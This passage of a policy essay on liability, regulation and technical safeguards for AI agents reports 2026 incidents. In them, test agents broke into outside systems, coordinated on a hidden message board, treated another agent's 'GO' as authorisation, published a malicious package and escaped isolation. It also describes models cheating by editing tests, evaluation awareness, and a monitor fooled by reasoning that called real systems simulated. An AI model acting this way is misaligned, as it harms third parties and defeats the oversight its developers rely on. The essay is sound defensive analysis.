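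Dividing the damages among the agents' owners may not prevent the harm. If ten owners split a $2 million loss equally, each pays $200,000, so none has a reason to spend $300,000 on a precaution that would prevent the entire loss. Often no single owner can take such a precaution, because the outcome depends on what the other nine agents do.

An agent can also outlast the company it works for. Suppose a travel company uses an agent to collect unpaid bills from customers. The company closes, but it has already paid for the agent's server and model account until the end of the year. The agent keeps demanding money, including from people who have already paid, and nobody reads their complaints.

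The travel company could have foreseen this and set the agent to stop unless someone renewed its permission every month. But a penalty gives the company no reason to do so if it expects to be gone when the claims arrive, because it then expects to pay nothing. This is an extreme case of the judgment-proof problem, in which the defendant has no assets to pay claims. The server company and the model host would still exist and could switch the agent off, so penalizing either of them for ignoring complaints would do more good than penalizing the travel company.

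### Harm that nobody can undo

Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and developers cannot show that their current precautions would prevent one. The developer would be the right party to penalize, but no developer could pay the damages for millions of deaths.

A penalty may also come too late for others to learn from it. If the phone network pays for harassing its customers, other companies can change their agents before those agents do the same. After a catastrophe, there may be no comparable second case to prevent. Weil's punitive damages for near misses would help only if a near miss came before the catastrophe.

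### Residual risk

Residual risk is the chance of harm that no precaution known to the principal can reduce. In the phone network example, the agent could do $2 million of harm, and the network could choose human approval, log review or no oversight. Suppose there is an additional 1% chance of the same harm whichever option the network chooses. For instance, the agent might make offers that each look harmless to a reviewer but together illegally discriminate against older customers.

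The extra risk adds $20,000 to the expected harm under every option.

| Oversight | Cost | Total risk | Expected harm | Network's cost at q = 1 | At q = 0.3 | At q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 6% | $120,000 | $120,000 | $36,000 | **$12,000** |
| Log review | $10,000 | 3% | $60,000 | $70,000 | **$28,000** | $16,000 |
| Human approval | $30,000 | 1.5% | $30,000 | **$60,000** | $39,000 | $33,000 |

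The ranking in each column is the same as before. A network that is certain to pay still chooses human approval, which saves it $10,000 over log review. Liability for the residual risk therefore does not lead the network to take more care. Higher damages would not help either. If a court doubled them, the residual risk would add $40,000 to the cost of every option, and the network would make the same choice.

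The residual risk does affect whether the network runs the agent at all. Previously, a network certain to pay would run any agent worth more than $40,000 a year to it, but now the agent has to be worth more than $60,000. If the network abandons an agent worth $50,000, it prevents all the harm that agent might have done, including harm no one knew how to prevent. But agents worth more than $60,000 still run, and they are no safer than before.

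Under negligence, the threshold stays at $30,000, the cost of approval, because a careful network owes nothing for the remaining risk. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. It is inadequate in this example because agents worth between $30,000 and $60,000 would run even though they cost society more than they are worth.

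Strict liability discourages the right deployments only if the network estimates the residual risk well. If the network thinks the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, it will run any agent worth more than $42,000, including the one worth $50,000.

### How little a developer can rule out

The developer is usually best placed to estimate the risk of misalignment, since it trained the model and has the most evidence about it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, rather than limited to some contexts. If they did, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

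The report lists substantial limitations. Models may have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, and relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Models may also show more evaluation awareness, or recognition that they are being tested, than Anthropic thinks. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass many tests and still be dangerous.

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples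 that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This was a relatively lightweight review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The review is therefore better evidence of how little the report establishes than of how large the risk is. That still matters for deterrence, because if models are safe mainly for lack of the capability to cause a catastrophe, the risk could grow unnoticed as they improve. The developer would then underestimate its expected penalty, even if courts were certain to impose one.

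METR (2026) had raised similar concerns in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But it noted some minor misaligned behavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and thought there might be more. It also said it was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

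METR did not yet know about the January break-in by an early version of the same model. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company came across the relevant transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR. The break-in did not happen in public use, so METR's remark was accurate. But the lack of known incidents is less reassuring if nobody has searched all the logs.

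Developers and reviewers can also disagree about whether a model has reached a warning threshold. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from AI systems that automate AI research was low as of July. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

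### The case for strict liability

Supporters of strict liability can accept all of this and still defend the rule. Under strict liability, a company is liable even for harm it could not have foreseen, so it has a reason to investigate risks it does not yet understand and to run fewer agents until it does.

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) presents a formal model, which implies that an injurer that pays for all the harm it does will investigate a risk whenever the information is worth its cost to society.

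For example, suppose the phone network will run its agent for one more year, with a residual risk that costs it $20,000. A $6,000 study has a 50% chance of finding a $5,000 precaution that would eliminate this risk. The precaution would save the network $15,000, so the study is worth $7,500 on average, and the network should pay for it. Under a negligence rule, the network would have no financial reason to pay for the study unless courts treated the failure to investigate as careless.

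Tracing still matters because if the network expects to pay in only 30% of cases, the residual risk costs it $6,000. The precaution would then save it $1,000, so the study would be worth only $500 to it.

The incentive is much stronger if the developer pays. A developer with 1,000 customers like the network would face $20 million a year in residual risk, so it could justify research that no single customer would fund. This is the best reason to make developers strictly liable for misalignment that their tests miss, even though no reliable precaution exists yet.

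Strict liability also offers a compromise on machines whose behavior nobody can predict. According to Krook, Andreas Matthias, who coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, thought society would have to either ban such machines or accept that no one was responsible for them. Under strict liability, a company may run such a machine if it is willing to pay for whatever harm the machine does.

### Research that rivals can use

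Shavell's result is less encouraging if other companies benefit from the research. Suppose four developers each have 1,000 customers like the phone network. A $30 million study would let all four eliminate the residual risk, saving them a combined $80 million in a year. No developer would fund the study alone, because it would save only $20 million. If the four shared the cost equally, each would pay $7.5 million and come out $12.5 million ahead.

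Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, says that AI companies face social and legal barriers to sharing detailed information privately, and that attempts to share evidence this way have proved very difficult. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that competitors learn about each other's work mainly from public papers and reports, which would be more helpful if they were more detailed.

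Cotra wants companies to publish much more evidence about risk, so that others can check it and copy what works. That would probably make AI safer overall, but it would also weaken the incentive that liability gives each company to pay for research, because a company that funds a study gets a smaller share of the benefits when rivals can learn more from it.

Secrecy would not solve the problem, because a developer that hid its discovery would still save only $20 million and the other developers' customers would remain at risk. Companies do keep some research secret. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".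 The redactions are only indirect evidence about safety research, which companies may be more willing to share.

Real research is also less predictable than the $6,000 study. Cotra points out that researchers have not agreed on how to test whether more capable AI systems would try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the benchmark. A developer may therefore spend a lot on research without knowing whether that research has reduced its expected damages.

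### Limited assets and competitive pressure

A developer with limited assets has less incentive to study the largest risks. Suppose a developer has $50 billion, and its model has a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer can lose only $50 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million. It would spend at most $100 million to eliminate the risk, even though eliminating it is worth $2 billion to society.

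Even when every developer is strictly liable, competition can lead one to skip safety research if the research would delay a release. Skipping it should raise the damages the developer expects to pay, so competition alone need not make carelessness profitable. But suppose a study would save a developer $20 million in expected damages and delay its model by three months, and the developer would lose $100 million in profit to rivals during that time. It will skip the study. The delay would cost society much less than $100 million, since many customers would buy a similar model from a rival. Damages equal to the harm do not correct for this difference.

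Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, thinks this kind of pressure affects the whole industry, though this is an insider's informed judgment rather than a measurement. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety".

Companies sometimes accept commercial costs for safety. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the 2026 incidents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the company's record by listing costly decisions, including a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these decisions cost Anthropic a lot but thinks other considerations forced several of them. These examples are evidence against the view that competition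 always overrides safety, but they do not show that companies spend enough on it.

Strict liability's effect on risky activity depends less on research, because a company can leave an agent switched off without discovering anything, and it keeps all the savings in expected damages. The $60,000 threshold does restrain the phone network. But the developer with $50 billion would release its model if it expected to earn $1 billion from it, because its own expected loss is only $100 million, even though the expected harm to everyone is $2 billion. If it mistakenly put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02%, it would release the model for anything over $10 million.

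## Limits on what an agent can do before it acts

Limits set in advance can work where a penalty cannot, including when the phone network has misjudged its expected damages or could never pay them. A cap on messages can also stop campaigns that nobody at the network anticipated.

### Who can step in

Criminologists who study opportunities for crime describe three kinds of people who can prevent it. A handler supervises the potential offender, as a parent does, a guardian protects the target, and a place manager runs the setting, such as a bar or a car park. Lemieux and Abouzeid apply this idea to AI agents. It suits AI agents because nobody has to know the offender's motive to use it.

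| Position | Who holds it | What they can do | A gap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler | Developer and operator | Train the agent, set its instructions and permissions, monitor it, stop it | OpenAI did not monitor agents' reasoning in the ExploitGym tests |
| Place manager | Whoever runs the agent's machines, and the platforms it uses | Isolate machines, check accounts, limit activity | Anthropic's evaluation partner left an internet connection open |
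| Guardian | Potential victim | Check users' authority, detect intrusions, refuse requests | Hugging Face's security system detected the attack but did not alert on-call staff |

One organisation can have several roles. OpenAI both supervised the agents that attacked Hugging Face and ran the machines they worked on. Lemieux and Abouzeid assign developers the main responsibility for prevention in most of the cases they studied, but other parties had some of the easiest opportunities to prevent harm. For example, PyPI, the public repository where Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package, blocks some disposable email providers but had not blocked the one the model used to register. Lemieux and Abouzeid add that a victim who could easily have prevented an intrusion did not necessarily have a duty to do so.

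### Permissions and isolation

Narrow permissions limit the harm from both hijacked and misaligned agents, because they restrict what an agent can access and do regardless of its goal. The phone network's retention agent may need to read contract dates and offer discounts, but it does not need bank details or the power to close accounts. The main drawback is the work of deciding what each task requires, and an agent with too few permissions will fail at legitimate work.

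Permissions are often wider than their owners realise. OpenAI gave many of its research agents a shared login to its internal software store so that they could install packages. The agents used that login to build their first message board, and OpenAI found that they did not need to exploit any vulnerability to do so. A login that let them download packages but not upload files would have blocked this use of the store.

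*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how tighter permissions affect coding agents' cheating and their performance on ordinary tasks. It gave agents tasks in which the automated tests contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents then did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved ordinary performance and stopped them from cheating by editing the tests, though not from cheating in other ways.

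Isolation means running an agent on a machine that cannot reach outside systems. It protects third parties from whatever the agent does, as long as the isolation works. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before each evaluation. Anthropic also asks these organisations to have the model look for weaknesses in the test environment beforehand, under close human supervision and without internet access.

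A quick test for internet access would have caught Anthropic's open connection, but OpenAI's machines would have passed because they had no direct access. The agents there got online through the software store. OpenAI now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, so a flaw in one service should not be enough to let an agent get online.

Some agents are useless without the internet, so AISI still plans to allow access in some tests. Staff will have to justify each case, and finer controls will limit which outside systems the agents can reach.

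### Saying what is off limits

None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack. AISI had not told its agents to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. Stating the scope takes a few sentences and addresses cases in which an agent wrongly assumes that it has permission.

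Anthropic measured the effect by replaying parts of Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company, adding different evidence each time. The table shows how often the model then acted against the company's system.

| Evidence added | Any action | Changing data, bypassing a login or scanning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing an established business | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
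| A note in the instructions forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already written that the company was real, so more proof made little difference. Its conduct depended on whether it seemed to have permission. The banner came from the target's side, and a potential victim could post one for almost nothing, although an agent working for a criminal might well ignore it.

Agents become less likely to follow an instruction as they keep working. Anthropic also replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder to stay within the hosts, services and accounts named in the task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but stopped in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since then. Operators can repeat a reminder, but they should also use software to enforce important boundaries.

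Anthropic now advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if someone has left a connection open. Anthropic thinks the old wording, which is false in that case, may have led Claude to question whether the systems it found were real.

Instructions seem to work less well on difficult tasks. Zhong and colleagues found that strictly worded instructions cut cheating by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, from 92% to 1% on short programming problems, but only from 66% to 54% on larger software projects.

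### Human approval for acts nobody can undo

An operator can require an agent to get a person's approval before it deletes an account, pays a stranger or cancels someone's place in a queue. Approval is most useful when the agent has misunderstood its goal, because the person can catch the mistake before it does permanent harm. Opus 4.7 appears to have deleted a user's account during its attack on the real company, and a human reviewer would have had an obvious reason to refuse that deletion.

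Approving every action is usually impractical. If the retention agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all would take more than 33 hours a day. If only 20 are irreversible, reviewing those would take 40 minutes. Choosing the 20 is difficult because some actions that look harmless cannot be undone. For example, reading a medical file changes nothing in the database, but the disclosure cannot be reversed.

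People also approve things they should not. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about its training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. A person who sees hundreds of requests a day is likely to make the same mistake.

Approval must come from someone entitled to give it. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on the company's systems. Another agent wrote "GO" on the message board, and OpenAI reports that the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. An approval system should therefore accept answers only from identified people, through a channel that agents cannot write to.

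Software can do some of the reviewing. OpenAI's coding product has an optional mode in which a second model checks any action that needs elevated permissions, then blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary tests on records of the Hugging Face attack, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried.

### Caps on money, volume and time

Caps limit any harm that grows with repetition. A limit on requests per hour would contain the misconfigured price-monitoring agent, whether its operator or the website set the limit. A cap also works without anyone judging whether a particular request is harmful.

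Limits on running time deserve more attention, because several of the 2026 agents did their worst damage late. OpenAI found that agents given longer to work were more likely to probe their test environment and join the message board. According to Anthropic's records, Mythos 5 published its malicious package at around its 1,400th action. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model found the real company at about its 1,816th action. A cap of 1,300 actions would have ended both runs first, but that number is easy to choose only because the records show when these events happened. The cap also would not have stopped the unreleased research model, which began breaking into outside systems before its 800th action.

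A tight cap on an agent's actions or running time can block valuable work. After an outage, a phone company may need to message every customer at once. Many companies want agents because agents can work for hours, and a laboratory that cuts every test short will not learn what its model can do.

Caps on individual agents also do little to limit groups of agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pooled their work and computing power across separate runs, so together they did far more than any one of them could have done alone. A spending cap covers only the money that the operator provides. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use credentials for payment companies when it needed a phone number to register an email account.

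### Monitors that can stop an agent

A monitor is software, often another AI model, that checks an agent's actions and sometimes its written reasoning. It can detect problems that nobody listed in advance. But to prevent harm, it has to block the agent or alert someone with the authority to stop it. AISI had no monitor built to watch its tests and took three days to notice the unsanctioned actions.

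Anthropic's new monitor for its own tests blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For agents that work over long periods, OpenAI has built a monitor that checks the whole session, since a series of steps can reveal more than any single step. It pauses the session for the user to review, and the user can let the agent continue after a false alarm.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, which makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. The rule would probably have required on-call staff to pause the test they allowed to continue on 27 June, two weeks before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

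A pause helps only if someone finds the problem before the restart. After the July outage, OpenAI resumed its tests before the responsible leaders understood the message board, so its revised procedures also specify who can approve a restart.

Even a well-run pause can come too late. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system finding something concerning, and staff then have another 30 minutes to decide. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but 15 systems installed it. To prevent harm that happens this quickly, a monitor has to act before the agent does.

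Anthropic checked whether two monitors it had not used in the tests would have caught its first three incidents. One, the "auto mode" of its coding product Claude Code, checks each action before it runs. The other reads transcripts afterwards.

| Incident | Auto mode | Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Blocks 66% of actions | Misses the incident, flagging about 1% of actions |
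| Opus 4.7 | Blocks 55% of actions | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Unreleased research model | Blocks 7% of actions | Flags the incident after the model writes about the harm |

The transcript monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning described the real systems as simulated, and the monitor treated that description as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Auto mode may have done badly with the research model because the model's attack looked much like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode is supposed to permit.

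Anthropic's cyber filters would have blocked all three runs almost immediately because the instructions described a hacking exercise. The filters are therefore no use to a laboratory that wants to run such an exercise.

### A way to give up

On 8 May, during training, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it could not open. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept working on it and eventually tried to reach the internet through the software store. In Anthropic's January incident, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the exercise, but a configuration mistake had disabled the command for doing so. The model tried to give up eight times, and between attempts it broke into other people's systems.

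Developers and operators can give an agent a working command to end a task and assure it that using the command for a good reason will not count against it. Anthropic tested this by replaying the unreleased research model's run. When the option was available from the start of the replay, just after the model found that its target had shut down, it abandoned the task within four turns every time. Later in the run, when the model was reasoning about whether the internet it had reached was real, it abandoned the task within ten turns 40% of the time.

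Zhong and colleagues tried something similar by letting coding agents stop and ask for a person when they found an error in the task. Cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, with a fairly small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much weaker, so this option may do little for some models. All of these models date from 2025.

An agent that is allowed to stop may give up too readily. Anthropic found that in 18.6% of the training episodes in which Mythos 5 argued its way around a rule or constraint, the model had invented an excuse to give up. Developers therefore have to reward agents for recognising tasks that really are broken, not simply for stopping. They can also set fewer impossible tasks. Anthropic and AISI now want evaluators to confirm in advance that an exercise has a legitimate solution.

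The phone network faces the same problem when it sets a target. If customers are leaving because of poor coverage, honest messages may not be enough to halve cancellations. An agent that can report this to a manager has an alternative to sending more guilt-inducing messages.

### What the limits cost

Companies buy agents to save time, and every approval step or blocked connection reduces the time saved. A competitor that skips these measures may release a product sooner. The burden varies greatly between measures. Adding a sentence about scope takes almost no effort, whereas OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

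Suppose a company spends $1 million on computing for its agents, and monitoring them adds $200,000. If the only risk is an accident that would do $10 million of harm, monitoring is worth its cost to society when it lowers the chance of that accident by more than two percentage points. It could plausibly do so at a company running hacking tests, but probably not at one whose agents summarise meeting notes, which should choose cheaper limits.

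A comparison by OpenAI suggests that agents can remain useful under strong safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task while attempting ExploitGym. The measured tendency could be more than a hundred times lower with the system prompt and harness from OpenAI's commercial products than with the lighter instructions researchers normally use. Customers already do useful work with those safeguards in place.

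The result is preliminary, and OpenAI is reporting on its own products. It says the tendency "can" fall this far, so the figure may not be an average. OpenAI also changed the instructions and the surrounding software together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that each of the developers' results comes from a combination of measures in one setting, and that none validates a single technique. Anthropic's replays separate the measures better, but they are also a developer's tests of its own models, and they start partway through runs that had already gone wrong.

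Adding safeguards to existing systems seems to have taken the laboratories more time than running them does. In August, a significant number of OpenAI's research workloads were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a monitor for them. A company that builds in these measures from the start should avoid much of that delay.

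### When a limit fails

Every measure here has failed or could fail, which is a good reason to use several. Suppose that isolation, a permission check and a monitor each fail to stop one dangerous attempt in ten. If their failures are independent, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three, but if the same flaw defeats all of them, one in ten does.

Whether safeguards are independent therefore matters more than how many there are. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. At least one of its two monitors would have responded to each incident. Auto mode would have blocked most of what Mythos 5 did, and the transcript monitor would have flagged the research model's attack, though only after the harm.

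Blocking one route can also send an agent down another, which criminologists call displacement. When a security service stopped an agent from downloading a public dataset from an Australian health agency, the agent soon retrieved the same file from another of the agency's servers. Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend checking for displacement after every new countermeasure. Failed attempts are useful evidence for this check. In the simulated town, for example, agents kept trying to commit crimes even though the blocks prevented them from succeeding.

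Better-behaved models would try to get past the limits less often. In Anthropic's simulation of its incidents, the only solution to a hacking exercise lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In a separate set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its test environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

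These rates are probably higher than operators would see in ordinary use, because the simulation software was designed to provoke bad behavior. The newer models also did serious harm only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. They might be more careful with real systems, or they might mistake real systems for fake ones, as Mythos 5 did. Until developers can tell which, a laboratory that runs hacking tests has to assume that some of its agents will try to leave the test environment.

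More capable models can also make old precautions inadequate, as AISI found after allowing open internet access. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to attack its research environments regularly, so that staff can find weaknesses before an agent does during a test.

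## Laws and insurance that require precautions in advance

OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their test environments after the 2026 accidents. A legislature could have required some of the same measures beforehand and fined any laboratory that ignored them, even if nothing had gone wrong. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four grounds for choosing between such regulation and liability: whether companies or public authorities know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm it does, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

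### Applying the four grounds to agents

Those who use agents usually know more about their own activities than a regulator does, which favours liability. The phone network knows what its retention agent is for and which customers it contacts, and a regulator would have to learn this about thousands of companies. But someone who installs an agent to book gym classes probably knows less about how agents misbehave than a specialist agency would. A regulator that received reports from every laboratory could also learn things that no single laboratory knows. Neither users nor regulators know a reliable fix for misalignment that tests miss, but a regulator can still require isolation and monitoring, which limit the harm whatever its cause.

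The case for regulation is stronger when the harm could exceed a company's assets, because the company could not pay the damages in full. A contractor with $500,000 cannot pay $2 million in damages, or a fine of that size. But a rule that requires human approval applies to it just as it does to a large company, and a regulator can also order the contractor to switch the agent off.

Regulation also has an advantage when those who cause harm may escape a lawsuit, especially if the harm emerges slowly or affects many people a little. Decades before a pension adviser's customers discover their losses, an inspector can find that the adviser's AI agent has not been tested.

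Liability often costs less to administer than regulation. Shavell counts lawyers' fees, litigants' time and the running of the courts among the costs of liability, but these arise mainly after harm, while a regulator has to check companies that will never harm anyone. Suppose 10,000 companies run customer-service agents, and 20 of them do serious harm each year. If an inspection costs $1,000 and a lawsuit costs $200,000, inspecting every company costs $10 million a year and suing the 20 costs $4 million. Liability loses this advantage when each harm is too small to justify a lawsuit, as in the gym queue.

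All four grounds lean towards liability for the phone network, which is solvent and acts in its own name. They conflict for a frontier laboratory testing hacking agents. The laboratory knows more than any regulator, which favours liability, but it could not pay for the worst outcomes, and outsiders may not trace an accident to it. Inspecting such laboratories also costs little because there are few of them. An anonymous hobbyist has little money or expertise and is hard to sue, which favours regulation, but a regulator would also have trouble finding the hobbyist.

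### Using both

A legislature can use both safety regulation and liability. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither is necessarily better than the other and that using them together is generally best for society. Regulation falls short because the regulator lacks perfect information, and liability falls short because companies may escape suit or be unable to pay.

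Suppose, for example, that one company's agent could do $500,000 of harm and another's could do $10 million. The regulator cannot tell them apart, so it has to set one rule for both. The costs of oversight and the risks are the same as in the phone network example, and each company expects to pay for 30% of any harm. The last column adds the cost of oversight to the expected harm for both companies.

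| Policy | Smaller risk | Larger risk | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | No oversight | Human approval | $105,000 |
| Rule requiring approval | Human approval | Human approval | $112,500 |
| Rule requiring log review, without liability | Log review | Log review | $230,000 |
| Rule requiring log review, with liability | Log review | Human approval | $100,000 |

Combining rules with liability works best because the rule makes the first company review logs, and the threat of damages makes the second do more. With rules alone, a regulator would have to require approval at both companies, which is wasteful for the one with the smaller risk. Adding liability lets the regulator set a lower minimum.

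Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) conclude that under negligence law, companies that are unsure how much care a court will demand may take too little, and that a minimum standard can correct this. This applies strongly to AI agents, because courts have not settled what counts as reasonable oversight.

The benefit disappears if complying with the rule excuses a company from liability. The second company would then stop at log review, and the total cost would rise to $230,000. Legislators should therefore treat a safety rule as a minimum and let courts expect more from companies whose agents could do more damage.

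### Enforcement still needs attribution

A company can break a safety rule for the same reason it can neglect to take care. Suppose the law requires the phone network to have a person approve its agent's risky actions, and the network expects to pay for 10% of any harm. Including expected damages, approval would cost the network $31,000 a year and leaving the agent unsupervised would cost $10,000, so breaking the rule saves it $21,000. If a regulator inspects one network in ten each year, the fine has to exceed $210,000 to outweigh that saving. If better tracing raises the network's chance of paying damages to 30%, the saving falls to $11,000 and a fine of just over $110,000 is enough.

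Inspectors also need to know whom to inspect. A rule requiring human review of everything an agent publishes could not have been enforced against MJ Rathbun's operator, because nobody knew who that was. Regulation can partly avoid this problem by placing duties on parties that are easy to find, such as developers, model hosts and large platforms. It can also require operators to register before they start, so that the authorities do not have to identify them after an accident. The authorities would still have to trace operators who don't register.

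### The rules at the end of 2026

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act are the main binding laws considered here. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed two relevant US bills, and Singapore and NIST have issued or begun work on voluntary guidance. The table compares their scope.

| Measure | Status | Operators | Internal testing | Unintended misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | No | Partly | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic |
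| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Mainly in high-risk uses, from December 2027 | Mostly excluded before release | Yes |
| AI AGENT Act | Proposed | Providers of consumer agents | No | Partly |
| Secure AI Development Act | Proposed | No | Yes, before deployment | Only what testing finds |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Yes | Testing of agents before use | Yes |
| NIST's agent standards | In development | Yes | Not specifically | Only by limiting access |

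California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

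The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model evading control, or certain conduct without meaningful human oversight. That conduct includes cyberattacks and acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This wording avoids the gap in criminal law because it does not require proof that the model or its developer intended anything.

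The framework must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. But the law lets each developer choose its own safeguards and places no duties on operators.

Penalties are low for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large. Enforcement also depends on somebody noticing a breach. In February, Fortune (2026) reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released a model without misalignment safeguards that its own framework required. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026)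 reports a September allegation by the same group that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control. The Midas Project could make these allegations only because OpenAI had published its commitments.

**The European Union.** The AI Act regulates both AI systems and the general-purpose models inside them. On 2 August 2026, regulators gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Lemieux and Abouzeid note that providers of the most capable models, those classed as having "systemic risk", must report serious incidents without undue delay.

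Duties for most high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, now start on 2 December 2027. They will apply to some operators, and a company that converts someone else's system to a high-risk use also takes on the provider's duties. The phone network's retention agent would probably not count as high-risk. The Act also excludes most research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover a laboratory's accident with an unreleased model. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

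**Warner's bills.** Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. The bill concerns agents that shop or manage accounts for consumers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it would require large platforms to admit registered agents on fair terms. In return, the agents' providers would register with the FTC and accept duties to protect users' data, avoid foreseeable harm, follow instructions and keep auditable records. The FTC could remove a provider that broke the rules and seek penalties, which might be calculated per user.

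According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the bill would require a user's authorisation to be documented, limited in scope and revocable. This could prevent some unwanted purchases, but the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. Its duties also seem designed mainly to protect the agent's own user, so the stranger who lost a place in the gym queue might gain little from it.

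Warner's Secure AI Development Act is more relevant to the 2026 accidents. It would create a mandatory secure environment for testing the most advanced models before deployment and a voluntary incident-reporting system based on aviation's, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda Focused on Responsible Innovation* (2026). A secure environment might have contained OpenAI's agents, depending on how well its builders anticipated routes like the software store. If Congress does not pass the two bills before its term ends on 3 January 2027, a member would have to reintroduce them.

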